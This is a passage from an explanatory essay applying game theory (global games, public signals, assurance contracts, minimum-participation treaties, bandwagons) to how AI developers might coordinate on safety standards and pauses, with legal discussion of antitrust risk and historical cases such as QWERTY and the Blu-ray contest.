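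If the burden is an uncertain amount c instead of 6, a developer gets 10x − c if it adopts and 0 if it does not. When everyone knows c, each developer does better by adopting if c is below 0 and by staying out if c is above 10, whatever the others do. If c is between 0 and 10, "all adopt" and "none adopt" are both equilibria.

Now suppose each developer has only its own estimate of c, with an error equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. A developer whose estimate is exactly 10 thinks each rival is as likely to have a higher estimate as a lower one. Rivals with higher estimates will stay out, so the developer can expect at most half of its rivals to adopt. Adopting would then bring a benefit of at most 5 for a cost of 10, so it stays out.

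The same is true at slightly lower estimates, and working through the probabilities rules out adoption at any estimate above about 8.9. Once everyone understands that nobody adopts above 8.9, the same reasoning lowers the limit to 8.1, then to 7.5, and eventually to 5. It stops there because adoption by half the rivals is then enough to cover the cost. The argument also works from the other end. A developer with an estimate of 0 expects at least half its rivals to adopt, so it adopts too. So do developers with slightly higher estimates, and repeating the reasoning raises this lower limit to 5. The only strategy left is to adopt if one's estimate is below 5 and stay out if it is above.

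A shorter way to find the cutoff is to consider a developer, one of ten, whose estimate is right at it. Its estimate is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. The rivals with lower estimates adopt, so the number of rivals adopting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The developer therefore treats every adoption share as equally likely, and x is 0.5 on average. Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the right decision without elaborate reasoning about beliefs. Each estimates the cost, treats every share of adopters as equally likely, and picks the better option.

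At a cost of 6, developers whose private estimates of the cost have very small errors all stay out, although each would earn 4 if all adopted. If a subsidy or a rule lowers the cost to 4, they all adopt, whereas if everyone knew the cost exactly, both equilibria would still exist. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would be enough, but making adoption the best choice whatever the others did would take more than 6. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) makes this point about policy in general. It also cites a result by Sakovics and Steiner (2012) that the best policy fully subsidizes only some players, choosing those who matter most for the change or have the least reason to join it.

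The required subsidy is larger when holdouts can take business from adopters. If a non-adopter earns t·x, the cutoff is (10 − t)/2, so at t = 2 a cost of 4 is right at the cutoff. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with t = 5 and a cost of 6, a fine of 2 made "all adopt" an equilibrium again. The global-games argument implies that the fine would have to exceed 3.5 before developers chose to adopt.

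### Why a public estimate has so much influence

Suppose a standards institute publishes its own estimate of c. Errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 for the institute's estimate and 1 for each developer's private estimate. A developer trying only to estimate the cost would give its own estimate four times as much weight as the institute's. If the institute lowered its figure from 6 to 4, that would offset a rise of only 0.5 in the developer's private estimate.

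In Morris and Shin's model, a developer adopts only if its own estimate of the cost is below 1.85 when the institute's public estimate is 6, but adopts at anything below 8.15 when the public estimate is 4. A fall of 2 in the public estimate therefore offsets a rise of about 6.3 in the developer's own. A low public estimate suggests that the cost is low and also that rivals, who have all seen it, are more likely to adopt. Each developer knows that the others are drawing the same conclusion, which makes adoption even more attractive. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier and use it to explain why financial markets can react strongly to a central bank announcement that states the obvious, and why a conference call with hundreds of traders moves the market more than private briefings with the same content.

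An error in a published estimate can therefore do a lot of damage. If the true cost is 4 and developers have only their private estimates, about 84 percent of them adopt the standard. If the institute publishes an estimate of 6, only about 2 percent do. But an underestimate can help. At a true cost of 6, a published estimate of 4 raises adoption from about 16 percent to 98 percent, and nearly everyone is better off. An institute that favors the standard would therefore be tempted to understate the cost, and developers who suspected this would discount its figures.

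More accurate public information can also make the outcome harder to predict. If the institute's typical error falls below about 1.7 while the private errors stay the same, and its estimate is near 5, there are again several equilibria. Companies can also get public information without an institute, by watching share prices and one another. Angeletos and Werning found that when people learn from market prices, several equilibria can return even if private errors are small. Morris and Shin listed this among the criticisms of the theory in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), and added that it is hard to argue over the relative accuracy of public and private signals without knowing what those signals are in real life.

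According to *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), seeing what others do has two effects. A player learns something about the payoffs, which strengthens the argument for a single equilibrium, and can also coordinate more easily with others on any equilibrium. AI developers can see one another's announcements, so for them a cutoff of 5 is better evidence about which outcome is easier to reach than about which one must occur.

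Expectations can also shift while both equilibria still exist. *Equilibrium Shifts* (2016) treats the turning point of the euro crisis as such a shift. Earlier measures had failed to reverse the crisis, and if investors had kept betting against government debt, borrowing costs would have stayed high and weakened public finances further.

### A large developer that moves first

Developers could tell one another their estimates. Morris and Shin explain that this works if a firm that stays out gains nothing when others adopt, because it then has no reason to lie. But if firms that stay out gain from others' adoption, as they do with a payoff of t·x, each firm wants to persuade the others to adopt even if it doesn't intend to adopt itself. Its rivals therefore can't take its word, and visible adoption is more convincing.

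Suppose a developer with 30 percent of the industry adopts first and cannot reverse its decision. A small developer at the margin now counts on that 30 percent and treats every share of the remaining 70 percent as equally likely. It expects x to average 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the cutoff rises from 5 to 6.5, and at a cost of 6 the others follow. In the earlier threshold cascade, two developers of this size had to adopt before the small ones joined, because the small ones counted only adoptions that had already happened. If the large developer publicly and permanently refuses, the cutoff falls to 3.5, and a subsidy that lowered the cost to 4 would no longer be enough to get the others to adopt.

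Adopting first may also convey information. If the large developer has run the tests for a year, its decision suggests they are affordable. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) separated the effect of a large trader's size from that of its information in a model of currency attacks. Traders decide whether to bet against a currency that a central bank holds at a fixed exchange rate. The model represents the strength of the economy as a number, and the fixed rate collapses if the share of trading capital that attacks is at least as large as that number. When the number is from 0 to 1, the outcome depends on the traders.

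For example, suppose that an attack costs 0.4 and pays 1 if it succeeds, and that one trader controls 30 percent of the capital. All the traders have very precise private information, but the large trader's may be much better or much worse than the others'. Without a large trader, the fixed rate collapses when the strength of the economy is below 0.60. Corsetti and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds with one:

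| | Large trader much worse informed | Large trader much better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't see its decision | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Others see it attack first | 0.72 | 1 |
| Others see it hold back | 0.42 | 0 |

When the large trader is poorly informed, the others learn nothing about the economy from its decision, and a visible move matters only because it changes how much capital they can count on. When it is much better informed, they ignore their own information and copy it, whatever its size. Similarly, a small AI company that understood the cost of testing unusually well might influence much larger rivals if they could see what it did and believed their costs were similar. A leading company that already owned a testing laboratory might reveal little about anyone else's costs by adopting, though its market share would still matter.

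In the currency model, the large trader can easily go first because it cannot reverse an attack and loses nothing by moving before the others, who prefer to wait and see. An AI developer that adopts a standard first bears the burden until its rivals follow, and it can usually drop the standard later, so rivals have more reason to doubt that it will keep to it. Corsetti and colleagues also assumed that the large trader wants the currency to fall. If it would rather the currency survived, its presence makes attacks less likely. A dominant developer that hoped to avoid a standard could likewise discourage others from adopting it.

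### Global games in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory with 345 students in groups of 15. They reported the details in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) and published the study as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Each student chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each student saw a private number within 10 of Y.

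The table covers the most common version of the game. The observed figures are the average values of Y above which the risky option succeeded.

| | Safe payment 20 | Safe payment 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for everyone | 20 | 50 |
| Prediction with private figures | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private figures | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed when everyone saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

The prediction was fairly accurate when the safe payment was 20 but much too pessimistic when it was 50. Across all versions, showing everyone Y lowered the threshold by only 2.45 points, but it helped the groups coordinate on the better outcome. It did not make the results less predictable, as a return of several equilibria might have. The range of Y in which the risky option sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed was 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 with private. In an earlier experiment by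 Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, public information made no significant difference.

The students probably did not reason as the derivation requires. Many told Heinemann and colleagues that they took the risk whenever their figure exceeded the safe payment by some margin, such as 10 or 20, and adjusted the margin with experience. Other experiments suggest that people manage no more than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the running example, three steps from each end would rule out adoption above 7.5 and staying out below 2.5, leaving a cost of 6 undecided. Strzalecki likewise objects that people do not carry the reasoning in the electronic mail game to its logical conclusion. Treating every adoption share as equally likely requires much less thought, but the results at a safe payment of 50 suggest that people are often more optimistic than that.

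Limited reasoning also weakens the case against public information. In a later experiment, Heinemann and a coauthor found that people kept using their private signals even when they could gain only by matching one another. They also concluded that if people reason only two levels deep, more accurate public signals always raise expected welfare. But Fehr and Heinemann found that even random signals unrelated to the payoffs could move people away from the risk-dominant equilibrium, especially when the signals were public and easy to notice.

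Group size and experience may matter more than the accuracy of information. In experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, pairs of players reached the best equilibrium even under unfavorable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reached it only if they had already coordinated well in another version of the game. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, groups took the risk more readily at a safe payment of 20 if they had first played at 50, where success required fewer people. The lowest payoff from success, Y, at which they took the risk was about 5 points lower, twice the effect of showing everyone Y.

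## Commitments and incentives that make it safer to move first

In the running example, a developer that adopts a standard alone loses 6. Public signals can persuade it that this loss is unlikely. Other measures reduce the loss itself, for instance by paying early adopters or by letting a promise take effect only once enough others have made it.

### When one laggard spoils the result

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiments, published in 1990, used a harsher game than the running example. Each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. Effort is costly, so anything above the lowest is wasted. Every level of effort is an equilibrium, because when all players make the same effort, none gains by changing alone. The highest level is best for everyone.

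AI development resembles this game if one careless company can cause a disaster for all. Suppose adopting the standard still costs 6, but brings each adopter 10 only if all ten developers adopt it, and nothing otherwise. Adopting is worthwhile only if a developer is at least 60 percent sure that all nine rivals will adopt too. If the rivals decide independently, the developer has to be about 94.5 percent sure of each one, because 0.945 to the ninth power is roughly 0.6. With a single rival, 60 percent would be enough.

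Many people in the large groups began with high effort, but in each group somebody chose a low level. The others saw the group's minimum and cut back, and within a few rounds the groups fell to the lowest effort available. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached the highest level.

In a 2006 experiment, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let groups settle into low effort and then raised the bonus that everyone received for a higher minimum effort in the group. Effort rose and mostly stayed up after they reduced the bonus again. Large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones, perhaps because the bonus mainly gave everyone a reason to try again at the same time.

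A temporary payment could work similarly for a safety standard. If a government paid each adopter slightly more than 6 for one round of releases, adopting would be the best choice whatever the others did. When the payments ended, each developer would earn 4 by staying and 0 by leaving, so all would stay. In the prisoner's dilemma at t = 5, where a lone holdout earns 5, developers would start leaving as soon as the payments ended. A guarantee might cost less than a payment. The government could promise to cover adopters' losses if too few others adopted. If developers believed the promise and all adopted, the government would pay nothing.

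Also in 2006, Roberto Weber showed that large groups can coordinate well if they start small. He began with pairs and gradually added people who had seen how the group played so far. Some of these groups kept up high effort at a size where groups that started large failed. Newcomers had to know the group's history for this to work.

Two or three leading AI companies might likewise keep to a standard through several releases before others joined. But unlike Weber's pairs, who earned the full reward before anyone else arrived, these companies would not earn it while they were still few. In the earlier example, where two leaders each hold 30 percent of the industry, each leader would lose about 1.7 until the smaller developers followed.

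### Promises that wait for other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if enough others act too. An assurance contract puts such promises in writing, and its signers owe nothing until a stated number of parties have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose ten identical developers can sign a contract to adopt the standard, and the contract binds them only once six have signed. If only three sign, they don't have to adopt, so nobody risks the lone adopter's loss of 6. If exactly six sign, each loses only about 0.44 until the other four join, like the six committed adopters described earlier. Requiring seven signatures removes even this temporary loss.

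With a trigger of seven, a developer can't do worse by signing than by refusing, so it doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. It may still not sign, because one signature has no effect if nobody else signs. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organizer pay a small sum to everyone who signed if the contract fell short of its target. Signing is then better than refusing even if the contract fails, and if everyone signs for that reason, the organizer owes nothing.

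Companies' public statements are usually much looser than an assurance contract. Anthropic, for example, said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Two companies that both say this can keep their word without ever slowing down, because each is waiting for the other to act. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock because each company waits only for signatures, and then all the signers become bound at once. The contract also needs a date, a definition of what signers must do, and somebody to enforce it.

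A conditional promise protects the company that makes it but gives rivals less to rely on. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead. A rival waiting for someone else to go first could no longer count on Anthropic to do so in those circumstances.

### Treaties that need enough members

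Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which they take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The clause protects early signers just as an assurance contract does. It works less well when members would gain by leaving, as in the prisoner's dilemma at t = 5. With ten players, the payoffs there are:

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
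| 7 | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 4.44 |
| 9 | 2.89 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | – |

If the treaty needs eight members and seven countries have signed, an eighth will sign too, because it gets 1.78 by signing and 0 if the treaty fails. A ninth country would stay out, because it would get 2.89 by signing and 4.44 by not signing. Two countries therefore benefit from the others' restraint without joining, and every country would like to be one of those two.

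If a treaty takes effect only when all ten countries join, none can benefit from it while staying out, but any one of them can block it or demand concessions in return for joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every country on a list of those with nuclear technology, and a few holdouts have kept it from taking effect for decades.

A clause about entry also does little to stop members from leaving later. Even if the treaty said that it lapses when anyone withdraws, which would leave the deserter with 0, the nine remaining members would do better to carry on, since they would get 2.89 each instead of nothing. A country thinking of leaving can expect them to carry on, which would give it 5 instead of 4. To keep members in, a treaty has to penalize leaving, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did by restricting trade with outsiders.

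### A danger line that nobody knows

The threat of catastrophe can hold an agreement together without penalties if everyone knows how much restraint is needed. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in experiments modeled on climate change, published in 2012 and 2014. Players could contribute money, and unless their contributions reached a certain total, a catastrophe would cost all of them much more. Groups usually reached the total when they knew what it was, but when they knew only that it lay within a wide range, contributions collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Players in that condition pledged less than they had proposed for the group, then gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

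A simple example shows why uncertainty about the threshold does so much harm. Suppose each of ten developers would lose 1 by holding back and 5 in a catastrophe. If everyone knows that at least eight must hold back to prevent the catastrophe, a developer that expects exactly seven others to do so will give up 1 to avoid losing 5. It is therefore an equilibrium for eight developers to hold back, but it is also an equilibrium for none to.

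Now suppose the number of developers that must hold back to prevent catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each additional developer that holds back lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to that developer, but it loses 1 by holding back. Each therefore does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. The uncertainty has turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them lose 5 when they could have lost 1.

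If the range narrows so that the required number is known to be eight, nine or ten, the last developer to hold back lowers the risk by a third. That reduction is worth about 1.67, so "all hold back" is an equilibrium again. In Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiments, cooperation also returned once the range was narrow enough.

AI developers know less than the players did. Nobody has identified a level of capability at which catastrophe becomes likely, and people disagree about whether there is one. Safety tests that narrowed the range where such a level might lie could therefore help developers coordinate, even without locating it exactly. The amount of damage developers expect also matters. In the example, a catastrophe in which each developer lost more than 10 would make holding back worthwhile even if the number could be anywhere from one to ten.

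Companies could also agree to stop at an artificial line, such as a particular score on a test. Each would then know when the others are supposed to stop, but crossing the line would be no more dangerous than before. A company that thinks the danger begins much later would still gain by continuing, so the agreement has to include a penalty for crossing the line.

### Coordinated pausing

A failed safety test is the trigger in a scheme proposed in 2023 by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

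1. Developers or outside bodies test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
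4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only after it passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Because of the third step, a company that reports a failed test and stops knows that rivals building the same thing will stop too, so it will not lose ground to them. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what holds developers to it.

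| Version | What commits developers | Who checks | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The developers | Developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | A regulator |

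They considered the mutual auditor especially promising because it was a compromise between what would work best and what companies might accept, but they thought the law should eventually require pausing. They also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading AI companies had set up that year, require its members to commit to pausing. That would resemble Weber's method of growing a group from a small core.

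The scheme leaves its hardest definitions open, including which results count as a failure and which models count as similar. These definitions determine who has to stop, so companies will dispute them. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a trailing company might want a pause to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their methods during a pause and advance suddenly when it ended.

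Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows more support for the second step than for the third, since stopping because a rival's model failed is a much greater demand on a company. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits of their scheme.

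*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is a later proposal that focuses on what happens when prevention fails. It argues that companies underinvest in joint responses because each bears the cost while the benefits are spread widely. It recommends advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent coordination forums, modeled on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. Companies would also share their if-then plans with one another, including how they would decide what to do after a warning. This would help each company predict what the others will do, but it would not stop a company from abandoning its plan when following it became expensive.

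### Promises that rivals cannot check

A company that gains from its rivals' restraint can't win their trust with promises alone, even sincere ones, so its rivals need a way to check what it does.

Checking and penalties can partly substitute for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma at t = 5, a developer earns 4 by complying when everyone else does and 5 by cheating. If an auditor catches cheating 20 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed 5 to remove the gain. If the auditor never catches it, no penalty is large enough. If the auditor catches 20 percent of cheating but also wrongly penalizes honest developers 5 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed about 6.7, but above 80 honest developers would expect to lose by joining and would stay away.

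Alaga and Schuett point out that companies can break a pausing contract and pay the damages, so they suggest penalties that are tied to revenue and large enough to deter this. Auditors must also be sure that the company releases the same model they tested. Outside evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, examined a different version from the one the public received. One remedy is to compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model and have the company that supplies the computing power confirm that it matches the released model's fingerprint.

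Testing finished models can't show whether a company has secretly continued training. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, how quickly rivals must find out depends on the race. Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is meant to help detect secret training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls the evaluators' access to training the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable.

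### What competing companies may lawfully agree

Competition law can make a binding agreement legally risky for the companies that sign it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering justifications. Felstead warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way.

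In his analysis, GovAI's four versions carry very different levels of risk. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so its risk is low. A direct pausing agreement is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A legal requirement largely removes the risk, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. In private agreements, the features that make a pause credible to rivals, such as duties to notify and penalties for defecting, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

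Good intentions may not be a defense against antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders. But even a company that expected to win might not want years of litigation with triple damages at stake.

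European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. To reduce the risk of breaking competition law, Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, pass warnings through an auditor, and avoid retaliating against companies that don't join. The advice against retaliation rules out a private version of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

Focal points and cascades have a legal advantage here, because each company can adopt a standard on its own after predicting what the others will do. But plaintiffs may claim that public signals amount to an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies had coordinated a slowdown, largely on 12 September, the day their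 leaders endorsed a slower pace. They did not object to any company slowing down by itself.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could begin without an exemption. Officials in Washington were mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics of the industry agreed, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called it a ruse. But the idea had found supporters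 in Congress earlier in the year, when senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

Official guidance is a milder form of government backing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as the American Action Forum notes, and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published that November, opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A letter would reassure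 companies about federal enforcement but would not prevent lawsuits by customers or state attorneys general.

The White House has also obtained commitments without changing the law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Rivals can agree on these subjects more easily than on how fast to develop their products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation in November for limits on speed. A statute that set the limits itself would largely avoid the antitrust problem and could also bind companies that would never sign an agreement.

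## The record in compatibility standards

A compatibility standard, such as a plug or a network protocol, is one whose users gain simply because others use it. Once most people use one, it is self-enforcing, like Schelling's one-way streets, and manufacturers follow it without the threat of fines. The remaining uncertainty is which standard people will expect one another to choose, and when. If focal points and cascades fail even for compatibility standards, AI developers have little reason to count on them for a safety standard.

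### Networks that grow because people expect them to

Economists explain these standards by network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as with computers, where a popular machine attracts more software. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modeled firms whose customers must buy before they know how large each network will become. The customers choose based on the sizes they expect, and an outcome is an equilibrium only if those expectations come true.

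Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each customer values a network of 12 users at 26, one of 20 at 30, and one of 27 at 30.5. (The numbers are invented but fit the model.) A firm can charge 10 plus the value of the network customers expect it to have, minus the number of units the two firms sell together. Each firm chooses the quantity that maximizes its profit, given the other's quantity.

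| What customers expect | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks of 12 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| Firm 1 has 20 users, firm 2 has none | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| One shared network of 27 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 182 | 182 |

The first two rows differ only in expectations. If customers expect firm 1 to dominate, firm 2 can't find a buyer even at a price of zero, so the expectation comes true.

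In the last row, the firms have made their products compatible, so all customers share one network. Firms and customers together gain 729, compared with 600 when firm 1 dominates, but firm 1's profit falls by more than half. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make society better off, while firms with small networks tend to favor it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. The firm best able to lead an industry to a common standard may therefore be the one that would lose the most from it.

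### Early luck and the typewriter

A market can also settle on one technology when nobody looks ahead. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who arrive one at a time in random order, choose between technologies A and B, and keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it.

For example, suppose buyers are equally likely to be A-lovers or B-lovers. An A-lover gets 10 from technology A and 7 from technology B, a B-lover gets the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, buyers follow their own tastes, so the lead changes at random. Once A is four adopters ahead, even a B-lover gets more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. One technology wins in this way after an average of 16 buyers. If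 the first two buyers are B-lovers, A's chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 25 percent.

The winner need not be the better technology. If each adopter added 2 to the value of B instead of 1, everyone would be better off with B in the long run, but the market would still lock in to A if the first four buyers were A-lovers. Small subsidies can't reverse the result. With the original numbers, a B-lover would need a payment of more than 21 to choose B once A is 24 adopters ahead. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers who do look ahead can make things worse. But both technologies can survive if the gains from wider use run out at some point.

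One of Arthur's examples was the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys to keep his typewriter's type bars from jamming, and Remington began producing the machine in 1873. In July 1888, Frank McGurrin, who had taught himself to type on a Remington without looking at the keys, won a well-publicized speed contest in Cincinnati against a man using a different keyboard. Touch typing then spread, along with the layout McGurrin had used. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s, rival manufacturers were offering QWERTY too, even on machines that did not jam.

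In the 1930s, August Dvorak designed another keyboard, which Arthur wrote was reportedly 35 percent faster. David cited US Navy tests indicating that the increase in typing speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days. If that was true, offices around the world had wasted money for decades because each typist and employer was waiting for the others to change.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists in ways that favored Dvorak's design. They also found that Dvorak, who held the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and had probably been involved. In a 1956 government study led by Earle Strong, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. After that, they improved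 less with further training than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias, but later laboratory studies mostly found that the Dvorak layout had an advantage of a few percent, which is too little to justify retraining most typists.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) separate two questions that are often mixed together in this dispute: whether QWERTY won a fair test in the market of its day, and whether switching would be worthwhile now. An encyclopedia entry on path dependence, republished by FindLaw, sets strict criteria for lock-in: a better option must exist, people must know about it, and switching costs must be low. QWERTY has not met these criteria. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in a minute without asking anybody else to do the same, yet few people do. If expectations about what others would do had been the main obstacle, more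 people would probably have switched by now.

Typists, schools and employers each had more reason to adopt QWERTY as the others adopted it, so its rise is good evidence of a cascade, but only weak evidence that a cascade can trap an industry in a bad standard.

### Who starts the bandwagon

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available. It can't if firms have identical preferences and know everything about one another. They switch one after another, each counting on the next to follow, like the ten developers who decided in a fixed order. But when firms don't know how much the others want the change, they may all keep the old standard even though all would gain from switching, which economists call excess inertia.

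A small case shows how it arises. Two firms use the old standard, and each has an eagerness i for the new one, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each firm knows only its own. Its payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both switch | 10i − 4 |
| It switches alone | 10i − 9 |
| It stays and the other switches | −3 |
| Neither switches | 0 |

A joint switch benefits both firms if each has an eagerness above 0.4. Each can switch at once, or wait and follow if the other switches. Following beats being left behind when 10i − 4 is greater than −3, so every firm above 0.1 would follow. A firm that leads therefore has a 90 percent chance of company, and leading is worth 10i − 4.5 on average. But a firm that waits may get the benefit without the risk, if the other firm leads. At the eagerness where leading and waiting are equally good,

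10i − 4.5 = (1 − i) × (10i − 4),

where 1 − i is the chance that the other firm is eager enough to lead. The solution is i = 0.5. Firms above 0.5 lead, those between 0.1 and 0.5 only follow, and those below 0.1 never move.

Two firms that both have an eagerness of 0.45 would each gain 0.5 from a joint switch, and each would follow the other immediately, but neither would switch first. In this example, excess inertia prevents only about 3 percent of the switches that both firms would welcome. The share depends on how much a firm loses by switching alone. If switching alone brought 10i − 14 instead of 10i − 9, a firm would need an eagerness of about 0.57 to lead, and inertia would prevent about 8 percent of these switches.

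A bandwagon can also lead a firm to switch even though it would prefer that no firm did. A firm with an eagerness of 0.2, for example, gets −2 if it follows and −3 if it doesn't, so it follows.

Talking solves the problem when the firms agree. Two firms with an eagerness of 0.45 can each announce that they favor the change, and neither has a reason to lie. When the firms disagree, talking can make a switch less likely. A firm with an eagerness below 0.4 will announce that it opposes the change, and there is a 25 percent chance that its eagerness is below 0.1 and it would never follow. Its rival now needs an eagerness above 0.525 to lead, up from 0.5 before the announcements.

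Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that when an industry has to change gradually, early adopters suffer most from the temporary incompatibility, which adds to the inertia. But a change also strands users of the old technology, so an industry may switch too readily.

The contest between two successors to the DVD went from a long stalemate to a sudden bandwagon. Toshiba's HD DVD went on sale in the United States in April 2006, and Blu-ray, which Sony and others had developed, followed in June. Neither side's discs worked in the other's players. Film studios split between the formats, and many buyers waited for fear of choosing the wrong one.

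Warner Bros., which accounted for about a fifth of American DVD sales, released films on both HD DVD and Blu-ray. On 4 January 2008 it announced that it would drop HD DVD, which raised the market share of the studios committed to Blu-ray from about half to roughly 70 percent. Toshiba cut the prices of its HD DVD players by as much as half in mid-January, but this did not help. Netflix and Best Buy backed Blu-ray on 11 February, and Walmart did so on 15 February. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD on 19 February, 46 days after Warner's announcement, and Universal and Paramount, the last big studios supporting the format, switched to Blu-ray within days.

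Over those six weeks, the retailers and the other studios changed their estimate of which format would survive, though they had seen no improvement in Blu-ray discs. This is a clear expectation cascade. But a large company's move doesn't always start one. In August 2007, Paramount had dropped Blu-ray for HD DVD, reportedly in return for a large payment, and no other major studio followed. Paramount prolonged the contest by joining the side that was behind in sales. When Warner chose Blu-ray, its discs were already outselling HD DVDs by about two to one, helped by the player built into Sony's PlayStation 3, so Warner may have hastened an outcome that was coming anyway.

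### Committees and markets

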